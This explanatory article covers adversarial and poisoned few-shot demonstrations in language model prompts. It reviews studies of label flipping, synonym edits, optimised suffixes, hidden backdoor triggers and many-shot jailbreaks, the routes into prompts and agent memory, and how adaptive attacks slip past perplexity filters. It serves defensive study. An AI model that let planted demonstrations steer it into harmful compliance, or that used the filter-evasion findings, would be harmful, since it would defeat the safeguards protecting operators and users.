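# Input sanitisation and adversarial training against adversarial demonstrations in language model prompts

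## What are adversarial demonstrations, and how do they get into a prompt?

A large language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, the text it reads before it answers. Researchers call each example a demonstration, or a shot. An adversarial demonstration is one that an attacker has chosen or altered to change the model's answer. The two main defences are input sanitisation and adversarial training. Input sanitisation means detecting, removing or rewriting suspect parts of a prompt before the model reads it. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on attacked inputs, each paired with the correct or safe response, so that it resists similar attacks later.

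### Learning from the prompt

Demonstrations work because of in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, compared prompts with no demonstrations (zero-shot), one (one-shot) and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Larger models gained more from the extra demonstrations. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a few-shot prompt as a pattern of inputs mapped to outputs that the model continues.

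Suppose a company wants a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It could give the model four labelled reviews and then a fifth without a label.

| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| x1, y1 | A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast. | positive |
| x2, y2 | Flat jokes and a plot that goes nowhere. | negative |
| x3, y3 | The last scene had the whole row in tears. | positive |
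| x4, y4 | I looked at my watch every ten minutes. | negative |
| x_query | I would happily see it again tomorrow. | ? |

The unlabelled review is the query. Written out in order, a prompt with k demonstrations is (x1, y1, ..., xk, yk, x_query), which is nearly the notation that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, use. For a classification task, experimenters usually read off the probability that the model gives to each permitted label c and take the highest:

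answer = argmax over c of P(c | x1, y1, ..., xk, yk, x_query)

A language model's output probabilities depend on the text of its prompt, including the demonstrations. Anyone who can edit the demonstrations can therefore change those probabilities without changing the query or the model's weights.

### What an attacker can alter

The least visible change alters only the wording of a review and leaves every label correct. In x1, the attacker might swap "funny" for a near-synonym or misspell "wonderful", and a person would still read the same opinion. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed at most five words or characters per example, which was enough to severely reduce the accuracy of several open models.

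A demonstration can also carry a wrong label, as when y3 becomes "negative". Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced labels at random and found that performance barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples still showed the model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to lay out an answer. Random labels do more damage on some tasks. When He and colleagues randomised labels for Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 82.1% on film reviews, but from 73.1% to 43.6% on a four-way emotion task. An attacker can also choose wrong labels that do more damage than random ones. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, swapped labels adversarially in prompts of eight demonstrations. A Llama 2 model of the same size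 then misclassified 92.33% of the film reviews it had previously classified correctly.

In a third kind of tampering, the attacker adds a few nonsense tokens to the end of each review. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, either a word or a piece of one. The added tokens have no meaning for a human reader. The attacker uses an optimisation procedure to pick them for their effect on the model's output.

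A hidden trigger works by association. The attacker inserts some innocuous phrase into x2 and x4, whose labels are and remain "negative". The model picks up the link between phrase and label, and a later query that contains the phrase gets the answer "negative" however glowing the review. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, define this formally. Let S be the demonstration set after the attacker has added poisoned examples to the clean ones, x an ordinary query, and x̂ the same query with the trigger in it. The attacker tries to maximise

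P(true answer | S, x) + P(chosen answer | S, x̂)

The first term conceals the attack, because a classifier that goes wrong only when the trigger appears will pass any test whose queries lack the trigger.

In the last kind of tampering, the attacker replaces the film reviews with requests that a model ought to refuse, each followed by a fluent reply that complies. Wei and colleagues point out that this text is ordinary natural language, so a filter that looks for garbled strings will detect little of it. The demonstrations need not share the query's subject, because they convey a general willingness to comply. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on chat models, classifies the many-shot attack, which uses a very large number of these pairs, as poisoning of the conversational context.

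### What the attacker wants

These alterations serve four aims, and the same alteration can serve more than one.

He et al. wanted only to lower accuracy. When they replaced words with synonyms in every example, Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the model must have given the opposite label, or no valid label, most of the time. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, fell only from 95.1% to 81.5% with examples they had tuned on Llama2-7B.

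Other attackers want one particular answer whatever the query is. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) used appended tokens to make models label every review positive. A 2025 revision includes results for Meta's LLaMA3.1-8b. With eight tampered demonstrations, the model labelled 100% of positive reviews correctly but 0.0% of negative ones, down from 81.0%. With two, it still labelled 73.4% of negative reviews correctly.

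An attacker can also plant a trigger in the demonstrations, so that the attack takes effect only when the query contains the trigger. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, reached an average success rate of 95.0% on the OPT family of open models over three classification tasks, with every label in the prompt correct. Accuracy on queries without the trigger hardly changed. They also tried a variant that alters the template around the reviews instead of the reviews themselves. Because the attacker controls the query's template too, this variant affects every query.

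The fourth aim is unsafe behaviour, where the attacker wants help that the developer trained the model to withhold. Wei and colleagues report that harmful demonstrations against the mid-2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded on 81% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of about 500.

Most teams report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output sought, though He and colleagues instead report the model's accuracy with clean and with poisoned examples. The teams that report a success rate define success differently. Yu and colleagues measure the share of previously correct answers that the attack makes wrong. Zhao and colleagues insert the trigger into queries whose true label is not the attacker's target label and count how many answers change to the target. In their tests of unsafe behaviour, Zhou and colleagues count any reply that omits the stock phrases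 of refusal as a success. This favours the attacker, because a rambling or useless reply also counts. The same success rate in two of these studies can therefore represent quite different amounts of harm.

### How the examples get in

An attacker also needs a way into the prompt, and the route decides who has a chance to notice.

The simplest route is the user's own message. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) assumes an attacker who can reach the model only through conversation. Because the user is the attacker, only the operator of the service or the company hosting the model can check the examples, normally with software. Chat models receive a conversation as one long text, in which role tags mark the parts that come from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user and the assistant. A user who types out an imaginary conversation,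 including the tags, may get the model to treat invented replies as its own earlier ones.

Adversarial demonstrations can also enter a prompt through a shared example set, which somebody writes once and an application puts in front of every query. A developer can read a short set, such as eight film reviews, in a minute or two before adopting it, but the application's users can't read it. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole deployment, while users only submit queries. Zhou and colleagues assume a malicious model publisher who adds the tokens on the system side. Ren and colleagues also name shared prompt templates as a place where users may not fully control the examples.

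Many applications choose new demonstrations for each query instead. *Dr.ICL* (2023) uses a search program called a retriever to pick the examples in a store that best suit the query. The owner of the store can vet entries as they arrive, but the selection changes with every query, so in practice nobody reads the finished prompt before it goes to the model. The attacker is in a weaker position than with a fixed set, and may control only part of the store without knowing which entries the retriever will pick. In a simple version tested by He and colleagues, the application draws examples at random from a partly poisoned pool, and the attacker doesn't know the victim model, the template or the queries. Poisoning 10% of the pool lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews by more than 7 points, and poisoning 20% lowered it by 15. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in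 GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts tampering with external knowledge sources in the same class as demonstrations typed straight into the prompt.

An agent's memory is the most recent of the four routes. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps using software tools, and some agents save records of past tasks to reread as examples. The operator can inspect these records, but unless the operator sets up a check, the agent writes and rereads them without human review.

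### The advICL study

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could mislead a model by editing only the demonstrations. Their attack, advICL, changed characters and words in the example inputs but left the instruction, labels and query untouched. Each edited input had to stay close in meaning to its original, as measured automatically. The attack had access to the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, but not to the model's weights. It also had access to the query and its correct label, and it tailored the edits to that one query. Any wrong answer counted as a success.

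The team tested this on GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, open models that were small even for 2023, using one, four and eight demonstrations. The four tasks were to identify the sentiment of a film review (SST-2), the type of a question (TREC), the topic of an encyclopaedia entry from fourteen options (DBpedia), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). In one published example, a few small edits to demonstration entries on a river, a plant and a record changed LLaMA-7B's classification of a retired footballer from "athlete", with 89% confidence, to "artist", with 48% confidence.

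The table gives results for LLaMA-7B, in per cent. Success is the share of previously correct answers that the attack made wrong. The last two columns are for prompts with eight demonstrations and queries that the attack software had not seen.

| Task | Accuracy before attack, 8 shots | Success, 1 shot | Success, 4 shots | Success, 8 shots | Unseen queries, edits tuned to one query | Unseen queries, edits tuned to 15 |
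|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 77.8 | 59.39 | 91.33 | 97.72 | 32.96 | 72.32 |
| SST-2 | 92.2 | 41.90 | 44.01 | 56.42 | 23.80 | 40.95 |
| TREC | 58.4 | 41.95 | 78.43 | 90.75 | 8.57 | 50.08 |
| RTE | 61.8 | 77.63 | 99.66 | 100.00 | -2.22 | 9.66 |

The attack's perfect score on RTE is less alarming than it looks. With eight clean demonstrations, LLaMA-7B got 61.8% of this two-way task right, not far above guessing, and such uncertain answers are easy to change. On SST-2, where the model's accuracy started at 92.2%, the attack failed on more than 40% of the queries.

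The attack succeeded more often as the number of demonstrations rose, for every model on every task. Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make in-context learning less robust. Their experiment doesn't show whether more examples make a model easier to lead or whether the attacker simply had more room to make edits. Each demonstration came with its own allowance of edits, so the attacker could alter roughly eight times as much text in a prompt with eight demonstrations as in a prompt with one. A test that holds the total number of edits fixed would be needed to separate the two explanations. The finding concerns prompts in which the attacker can edit every demonstration, so it doesn't imply that adding clean examples makes a prompt more dangerous.

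A developer who skims a shared example set might well approve adversarial edits to it. Annotators reviewed 100 successful attacks on LLaMA-7B for each combination of task and number of demonstrations, and judged between 88% and 96% of them coherent, grammatical and fluent. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model (it is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token). With eight demonstrations, the edits raised it from 5.61 to 7.20 on DBpedia and from 10.21 to 16.53 on SST-2. With a single demonstration on SST-2, it fell from 46.80 to 36.73.

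An attacker who plants examples in a shared set usually won't know the queries in advance, so the last two columns matter more than the headline figures. Edits tuned to one query transferred poorly to others, and on RTE they slightly raised the model's accuracy. A second version of the attack, Transferable-advICL, therefore tunes the edits against 15 queries together. It cut average accuracy on unseen queries from 78.55% to 21.74% on DBpedia, but only from 63.89% to 57.72% on RTE. The transferred attack also weakened on RTE as demonstrations were added, with its success rate falling from 20.05% with one to 13.83% with four and 9.66% with eight.

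Later teams measured weaker effects. Yu and colleagues reran advICL on LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations and measured attack success rates of 33.64% on SST-2 and 14.32% on RTE, where Wang and colleagues had reported 56.42% and 100% on the first LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues used a similar attack as a baseline. Against LLaMA3.1-8b, it lowered accuracy on positive film reviews from 97.4% to 83.6%, while accuracy on negative ones rose slightly. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in how the teams ran the attack, not just from the newer models, because the same baseline had almost no effect on Vicuna-7b, for which the original study had reported a 67.08% success rate. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the advICL figures establish that demonstrations can be used for an attack but are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are. The token attack that Zhou and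 colleagues ran on LLaMA3.1-8b, which reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 0.0%, is a better reason for continued concern, although it assumes an attacker with full access to the model's weights.

### Where the defences act

A demonstration reaches the model in several steps. Someone writes or saves it, an application selects it and joins it to the query, role tags are added around the pieces, and the model reads the result. Input sanitisation can take place when demonstrations are added to a store or just before the model reads the assembled prompt, but only the later check catches text that came in through the user's message. Defences that add a warning or some good demonstrations to outweigh the bad ones also act just before the model reads the prompt, but they leave the suspect text in place.

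Adversarial training happens earlier, before there is a prompt to inspect. As *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (2023) describes, developers usually add adversarial examples to the training data and train the model by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights step by step to reduce error. Placing attacked examples with correct labels in a prompt may help with the current query, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the benefit doesn't carry over to the next prompt. A company that rents a model over the internet can sanitise everything it sends, but only those who can change the weights can use adversarial training.

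## Why does a model follow bad examples?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large amount of text, and it predicts better when its output depends on the kind of document it is continuing. For example, the line after two steps of a recipe is probably a third step. A prompt that contains demonstrations is also a document to continue. If every earlier question in it has received a harmful answer, another harmful answer is a likely continuation, whatever the developer intended.

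### Demonstrations as evidence

One influential explanation describes this as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked it out mathematically. In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs which words tend to follow which. A model that can infer the concept from the opening of a document can do the same with a list of demonstrations. Its prediction is an average over the possible concepts, in which the better-fitting ones count for more:

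P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each further demonstration moves weight towards the concepts that fit it.

The arithmetic is easy with only two hypotheses. Suppose the model is continuing either a conversation in which the assistant complies with harmful requests or one in which it refuses them. After n demonstrations of compliance,

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^n

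The prior odds are the odds of a compliant conversation before any demonstration. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable each demonstration is in a compliant conversation than in a refusing one. If the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 2, each demonstration doubles the odds. Five demonstrations bring them to 32 to 999, a probability of about 3%, so an observer who stopped there would think the model safe. Ten bring the odds to 1,024 to 999, a probability just over 50%, and fifteen bring the probability to about 97%.

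Weaker evidence means that an attacker needs more demonstrations. At a ratio of 1.1, the odds become even after about 72. Lowering the prior also has a limited effect. If the developer makes compliance a thousand times less likely at the outset, with odds of about one to a million, an attacker whose demonstrations have a ratio of 2 needs 20 of them instead of 10. In this simple version, enough demonstrations can overcome any prior above zero, provided that the ratio stays above 1 and the prompt has room for them.

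A prompt that lists unrelated examples jumps from one to the next in a way that few training documents do, which makes the concept they demonstrate harder to infer. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still settles on the best answer for that concept if each example provides more information about it than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help, and both the inputs and the labels carry information. This fits the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels often do little harm.

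To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, an artificial dataset generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. Small networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and this depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. The experiment shows that in-context learning can arise this way, but not that it did so in a commercial model trained on a large part of the web.

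### What post-training changes

Post-training is the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In Bayesian terms, it could lower the prior odds of a harmful conversation, or it could damage the model's knowledge of how such a conversation goes. Only damaging that knowledge would stop an attacker with a long enough prompt.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to tell these apart. They derived a formula for the probability of the demonstrated answer after n examples and fitted it to measured curves. For two tasks it is

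P(n) = [ρ₁ p₁^(En+1) + ρ₂ p₂^(En+1)] / [ρ₁ p₁^(En) + ρ₂ p₂^(En)]

where ρ₁ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, p₁ is the probability of the demonstrated answer given that task, and ρ₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for the alternative. E measures how much evidence the model extracts from each example. As n grows, P(n) approaches p₁. A lower ρ₁ delays the rise, while a lower p₁ puts a lower ceiling on it.

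They first trained small models from scratch on GINC data from five processes, then fine-tuned them on one of the five to suppress the other four. Light fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the model's knowledge of each task mostly unchanged. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before demonstrations stopped reviving the suppressed tasks. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, had a larger effect and lowered the fitted probabilities for every task, including the favoured one.

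Arora and colleagues then compared the Base and post-trained Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Instruct had lower priors on unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the fitted probability of the unsafe task rose towards certainty in both models. The team concludes that instruction-tuning only changes the prior.

Their own fitted values make "merely" too strong. On harmful requests, the ceiling p₁ was 0.85 for Base and 0.39 for Instruct, so post-training seems to have made compliance less likely even after the demonstrations had established the pattern. On three personality tests, with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, the ceiling instead rose from roughly 0.6 to nearly 1. The harmful-request figures measure only the probability of one fixed opening phrase, so they miss compliance worded differently.

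The formula's fit is weak evidence that models are Bayesian. Across seven post-trained models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163, measured as a fraction of the average observed probability. Three formulas with no Bayesian content had errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. All four fit poorly on harmful requests, which matter most for defence. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian formula's error was 0.01 on the psychopathy test and 0.35 on harmful requests. For the small Gemma 2B, it reached 1.21, which means the error was larger than the average observed probability.

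The Bayesian formula did better at forecasting on the artificial data. When the team fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula's error was 0.049 and the next best formula's was 0.062. This advantage disappeared when they fitted the formulas to half the curve. Arora and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

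More direct tests have mostly counted against the claim that models literally perform Bayesian inference. When the order of examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same, on average, after it fills in some missing examples with its own guesses, because the guesses add no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predictions held steady over short runs of guesses but drifted over longer ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) offers the claim some support, since it found that across five families of models without post-training, the larger and more capable ones came closer to Bayes' rule. But in October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal found in *From Prompts to Posteriors*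 that language models generally violate the rule when they update on evidence in a prompt.

The attack only requires that adding demonstrations moves the model's output toward what the attacker wants, whether or not the model follows Bayes' rule. Experimenters can measure this effect without a theory of why it happens.

### A power law for many-shot attacks

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) report the main measurements in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, then added a final query. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, on harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, and harmless questions that the attacker wanted the model to answer with an insult.

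The table gives the share of harmful requests with which Claude 2.0 complied, in per cent, as judged by an automatic classifier.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

On the psychopathy questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models adopt the behaviour.

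The subject of the demonstrations also mattered. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to comply with requests for deception, but a mixture from every category except deception did. This is consistent with the idea of competing hypotheses, because a narrow set fits "this assistant helps with discrimination" just as well as "this assistant helps with anything", while a varied set favours the broader reading. The experiment didn't test this interpretation separately.

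Success rates near zero conceal a lot of movement, so Anil and colleagues also measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower the more probable the model finds a given response. An NLL of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%, and an NLL of 1 to about 37%. On every task, the average NLL of the harmful response followed a power law in the number of demonstrations n:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

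C sets the starting NLL, α sets how fast further demonstrations lower it, and K is the floor it approaches. When K is 0, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on a log-log plot with intercept log C and slope −α.

The team summed the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of every token in one particular response, so the total is not an attack success rate. A long harmful answer can score in the hundreds even when the model readily produces another harmful answer in different words. The trend within a task is informative, but scores from a personality test with one-word answers can't be compared with scores from a request for a page of instructions.

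The simple Bayesian arithmetic doesn't produce this curve. With a constant ratio of 2 and prior odds of 1 to 999, the NLL of the compliant answer would be 0.03 after 15 demonstrations and 0.001 after 20, because each one would roughly halve it. Under a power law with α = 0.5, going from 10 demonstrations to 20 lowers the NLL by only 29%. In real prompts, later demonstrations must therefore shift the odds less than earlier ones.

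Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this into the odds:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + γ n^(1−β)

The constant γ is the strength of the first demonstration. A β between 0 and 1 makes each later one count for less. If the first demonstration doubles the odds and β is 0.5, an attacker starting from odds of 1 to 999 needs about 99 demonstrations to reach even odds, compared with 10 if they all counted equally.

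They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of personality questions and up to 128 demonstrations. They also shifted the model's internal activations by varying amounts, which in their account changes the prior. The probability of the demonstrated answer rose in an S-shape, slowly at first and then steeply, and the formula's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98. The formula also predicted well how many demonstrations would make the model switch to the demonstrated answer. A task with deliberately permuted sentiment labels, which is closer to the mislabelled film reviews that an attacker might plant, gave a similar curve.

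The held-out data in this test were nudges of different strengths, so the high correlation is only weak evidence that the formulas hold for prompts longer than those in the experiment. The discount β doesn't follow from Bayes' rule; the team added it to account for earlier measurements. The measured rise is well supported for these models. The formulas summarise it, but they diverge beyond the range of the data, where the discounted Bayesian curve eventually falls faster than any power law.

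### Intercept and slope

The power law is still more convenient for comparing defences. With K = 0, the NLL reaches 1 when n = C^(1/α). The values below are invented for illustration.

| Change | C | α | K | Demonstrations needed for NLL = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| Double C | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| Halve the slope | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 |
| Flatten the slope completely | 4 | 0 | 0 | never |
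| Raise the floor | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | never |

In a test with 16 demonstrations, a defence that doubles C raises the NLL from 1 to 2 and lowers the probability of the harmful response from 37% to 14%, but an attacker can get back to 37% by making the prompt four times as long. Anil and colleagues saw this effect when they trained against many-shot prompts, which raised the intercept and left the slope largely unchanged. Their changes to the prompt's format also moved the intercept but not the slope.

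A delay can be enough if the prompt has a maximum length. If an operator accepts at most 1,000 demonstrations, C has to exceed about 32, eight times its original value, to keep the NLL above 1 throughout. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might protect a model with a limited context, but object that an attacker can combine the demonstrations with another kind of attack that lowers the intercept again. In the example, bringing C back from 8 to 4 reduces the number of demonstrations needed from 64 to 16.

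If the slope is completely flat, adding demonstrations has no effect, so the NLL stays at 4 and the probability at 1.8% however long the prompt is. This helps only if the model was already unlikely to comply, because a model with a flat line at a low NLL misbehaves without any demonstrations. Raising the floor K is another permanent remedy. With K at 1.5, the probability can't rise above about 22%.

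The formula gives an infinite NLL for a prompt with no demonstrations, so the intercept describes a prompt with one demonstration and is only a rough guide to behaviour with none. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fit a variant, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which is finite at zero demonstrations and matches small demonstration counts better.

### The same curve for harmless tasks

The film-review classifier, like any application that teaches a model a task by example, depends on the model following patterns in its prompt. Training the model to ignore those patterns might stop the attack by flattening the slope, but it would also undermine these applications.

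Anil and colleagues ran six tests unrelated to safety, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions, on the base model Anthropic used to make Claude 2.0. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answer again followed a power law. They take this as some evidence that many-shot attacks and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, a defence against one could damage the other.

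A shared curve is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since many unrelated processes produce power laws. Anil and colleagues therefore added a toy derivation, which assumes that one component of the model averages a signal from every demonstration and passes the result on. The average of n random signals varies less as n grows, and the gap between the expected output and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This would hold for good and bad demonstrations alike. In its basic form, though, the derivation allows only the exponent α = 1, while the fitted exponents vary between models. Arora and colleagues object that curves which level off at both ends fit real models better than the one this derivation yields. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanism to later work.

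In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes on many tasks, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of harm. This pattern doesn't hold for every task. If it did, the models best at learning from honest examples would also be the easiest to mislead. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, results on two question sets fitted a formula in which the slope was the same at every size and only the floor changed. The two sets were TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. These slopes also can't be assumed to apply to the models of 2026. The later replication by Bigelow and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

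A useful defence therefore has to flatten the curve for harmful demonstrations and leave it alone for the rest. The comparison of the two Llama models suggests that this is partly possible. Arora and colleagues found that Instruct learned better from demonstrations than Base overall, except on harmful requests. But Instruct also learned the malevolent personalities better, so its post-training did not teach it to resist everything a developer would want it to refuse.

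## Can a filter find poisoned examples before the model reads them?

A filter can prevent poisoned demonstrations from changing a model's answer by removing them before the model reads them, but it can miss a poisoned example or discard a clean one. Most detectors in use began as defences against other attacks that tampered with a single input, so they don't necessarily work on a set of examples.

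### Perplexity filters

The simplest detector measures how natural the text is. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that passes a text X of |X| tokens if

−(1/|X|) × sum over i of log P(x_i | all earlier tokens) < T

The left-hand side is the average NLL per token, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The operator chooses the threshold T. The team set T to the highest average NLL of any harmful request in AdvBench. They also tried a windowed version, which splits the text into chunks of ten tokens and flags the text if any chunk exceeds T.

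Scoring a prompt in short windows helps when the tampering is short. Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews of 20 tokens each, with an average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 4 per token, and an attacker appends five nonsense tokens with an NLL of 12 each to one review. The average for the whole prompt rises only from 4 to 4.24. The average is 5.6 for the altered review alone, and 8 for a ten-token window that contains all the nonsense. An operator who screens demonstrations should therefore score each one separately, or in smaller pieces.

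Jain and colleagues tested the filter on nonsense suffixes that an optimisation program had tuned to make five small open models comply with harmful requests. At most 1% of the attacked prompts passed the basic filter, and none passed the windowed one. The basic filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter 8.9%. With one of the models, Guanaco-7B, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to refuse outright and suggested passing the flagged prompts to another defence. False alarms do less harm in a large store of demonstrations, where an application can discard a clean review and use another.

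The team also tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, which optimised the suffix for low perplexity as well as compliance. It passed the basic filter almost every time but the windowed filter only 20% of the time, and by then it was hardly more effective than no attack. A ten-token suffix did better. It succeeded 52% of the time on average before filtering and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reported an adaptive attack that succeeded against this kind of filter on a safety-trained version of Llama 2, so the team was too optimistic in inferring that evading such a filter might be difficult.

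Attacks written in readable prose can pass a perplexity filter without being adapted to it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a perplexity threshold on emails that contained hidden instructions for its Gemini 1.5 models. The threshold worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable instructions. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that a threshold strict enough to stop natural-looking poisoned entries in an agent's memory noticeably reduces the agent's usefulness.

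### How natural do poisoned demonstrations look?

ICLPoison, an attack by He and colleagues, chooses edits to demonstrations by their effect on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. The hidden state at the end of a set of demonstrations holds much of what the model has inferred about the task. In a preliminary experiment on Llama2-7B, the team added random noise to these states, and accuracy fell most when the noise reached every layer. They therefore scored each edit by the smallest shift it caused in any layer, so that an edit that left one layer intact would score badly. They kept the edits with the highest scores.

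The edits could replace words with synonyms, replace single characters, or append a suffix. The table shows the examples' average NLL per token, with Llama2-7B's percentage accuracy in brackets. He and colleagues call this average NLL perplexity, but it is the logarithm of perplexity as defined above.

| Task | Clean | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 5.48 (88.6) | 6.66 (18.5) | 7.45 (26.8) | 7.75 (20.4) |
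| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 4.66 (63.8) | 5.22 (15.3) | 7.37 (22.7) | 9.58 (13.6) |
| Emotion in tweets (Emo) | 5.02 (73.1) | 5.79 (11.9) | 7.27 (17.5) | 7.31 (12.7) |
| Sentiment in poems (Poem) | 5.39 (62.9) | 6.32 (18.1) | 8.64 (23.3) | 9.27 (17.2) |
| News topics (AG) | 2.37 (73.2) | 3.12 (13.6) | 3.84 (19.4) | 3.68 (11.9) |

On all five tasks, synonym replacement had the negative log-likelihood (NLL) closest to that of clean text. The suffix had the highest NLL on four tasks, and character replacement had the highest on news topics. An attacker loses very little by choosing synonyms, the less visible method, because they reduced accuracy about as much as suffixes did, and slightly more on film reviews and tweets. Synonym replacement was also the most resistant to paraphrasing by GPT-4.

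He and colleagues report these scores but no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. Their margins of error allow a rough estimate of what a filter would catch, provided that the margins describe the spread between examples, as their size suggests. With a threshold set at twice that spread above the clean average, the average synonym-edited example would pass on every task. The averages for the other two alterations would exceed the threshold on four tasks, but not on film reviews, where the threshold would be 7.80 and the suffix average is 7.75. Even conspicuous tampering can pass when the clean examples vary a lot, as short film reviews do.

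The edits did less damage to GPT-4. Its largest loss was on CoLA, where the suffix lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 69.6%. For current models, the size of these losses probably matters less than the fact that synonyms are hard to spot, since that doesn't depend on which model reads the text.

### Deleting one word at a time

A perplexity filter judges a whole text or a chunk of it. ONION, a method that Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed for backdoored models, looks for the individual word that doesn't belong. A backdoored model is one that somebody has trained to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. ONION computes the perplexity p₀ of a sentence, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

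fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION removes any word whose score exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without reducing the model's accuracy on clean text.

Suppose someone has inserted a meaningless word into "A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast" and the perplexity of the result is 400. Deleting the meaningless word might reduce it to 120, for a score of 280, while deleting "funny" might reduce it to 390, for a score of 10. With a threshold of 50, only the meaningless word goes. (These numbers are invented.)

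Qi and colleagues tested ONION on two older kinds of text classifier, BiLSTM and BERT. Across three tasks and five attacks, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. For BERT on film reviews, ONION removed the trigger word from 690 of 912 poisoned reviews. The attack succeeded on 18% of those 690, but on all 222 reviews in which the trigger remained. Mistaken deletions did little harm. In one case, ONION removed both the trigger and the harmless word "screen", and the classifier still gave the right answer.

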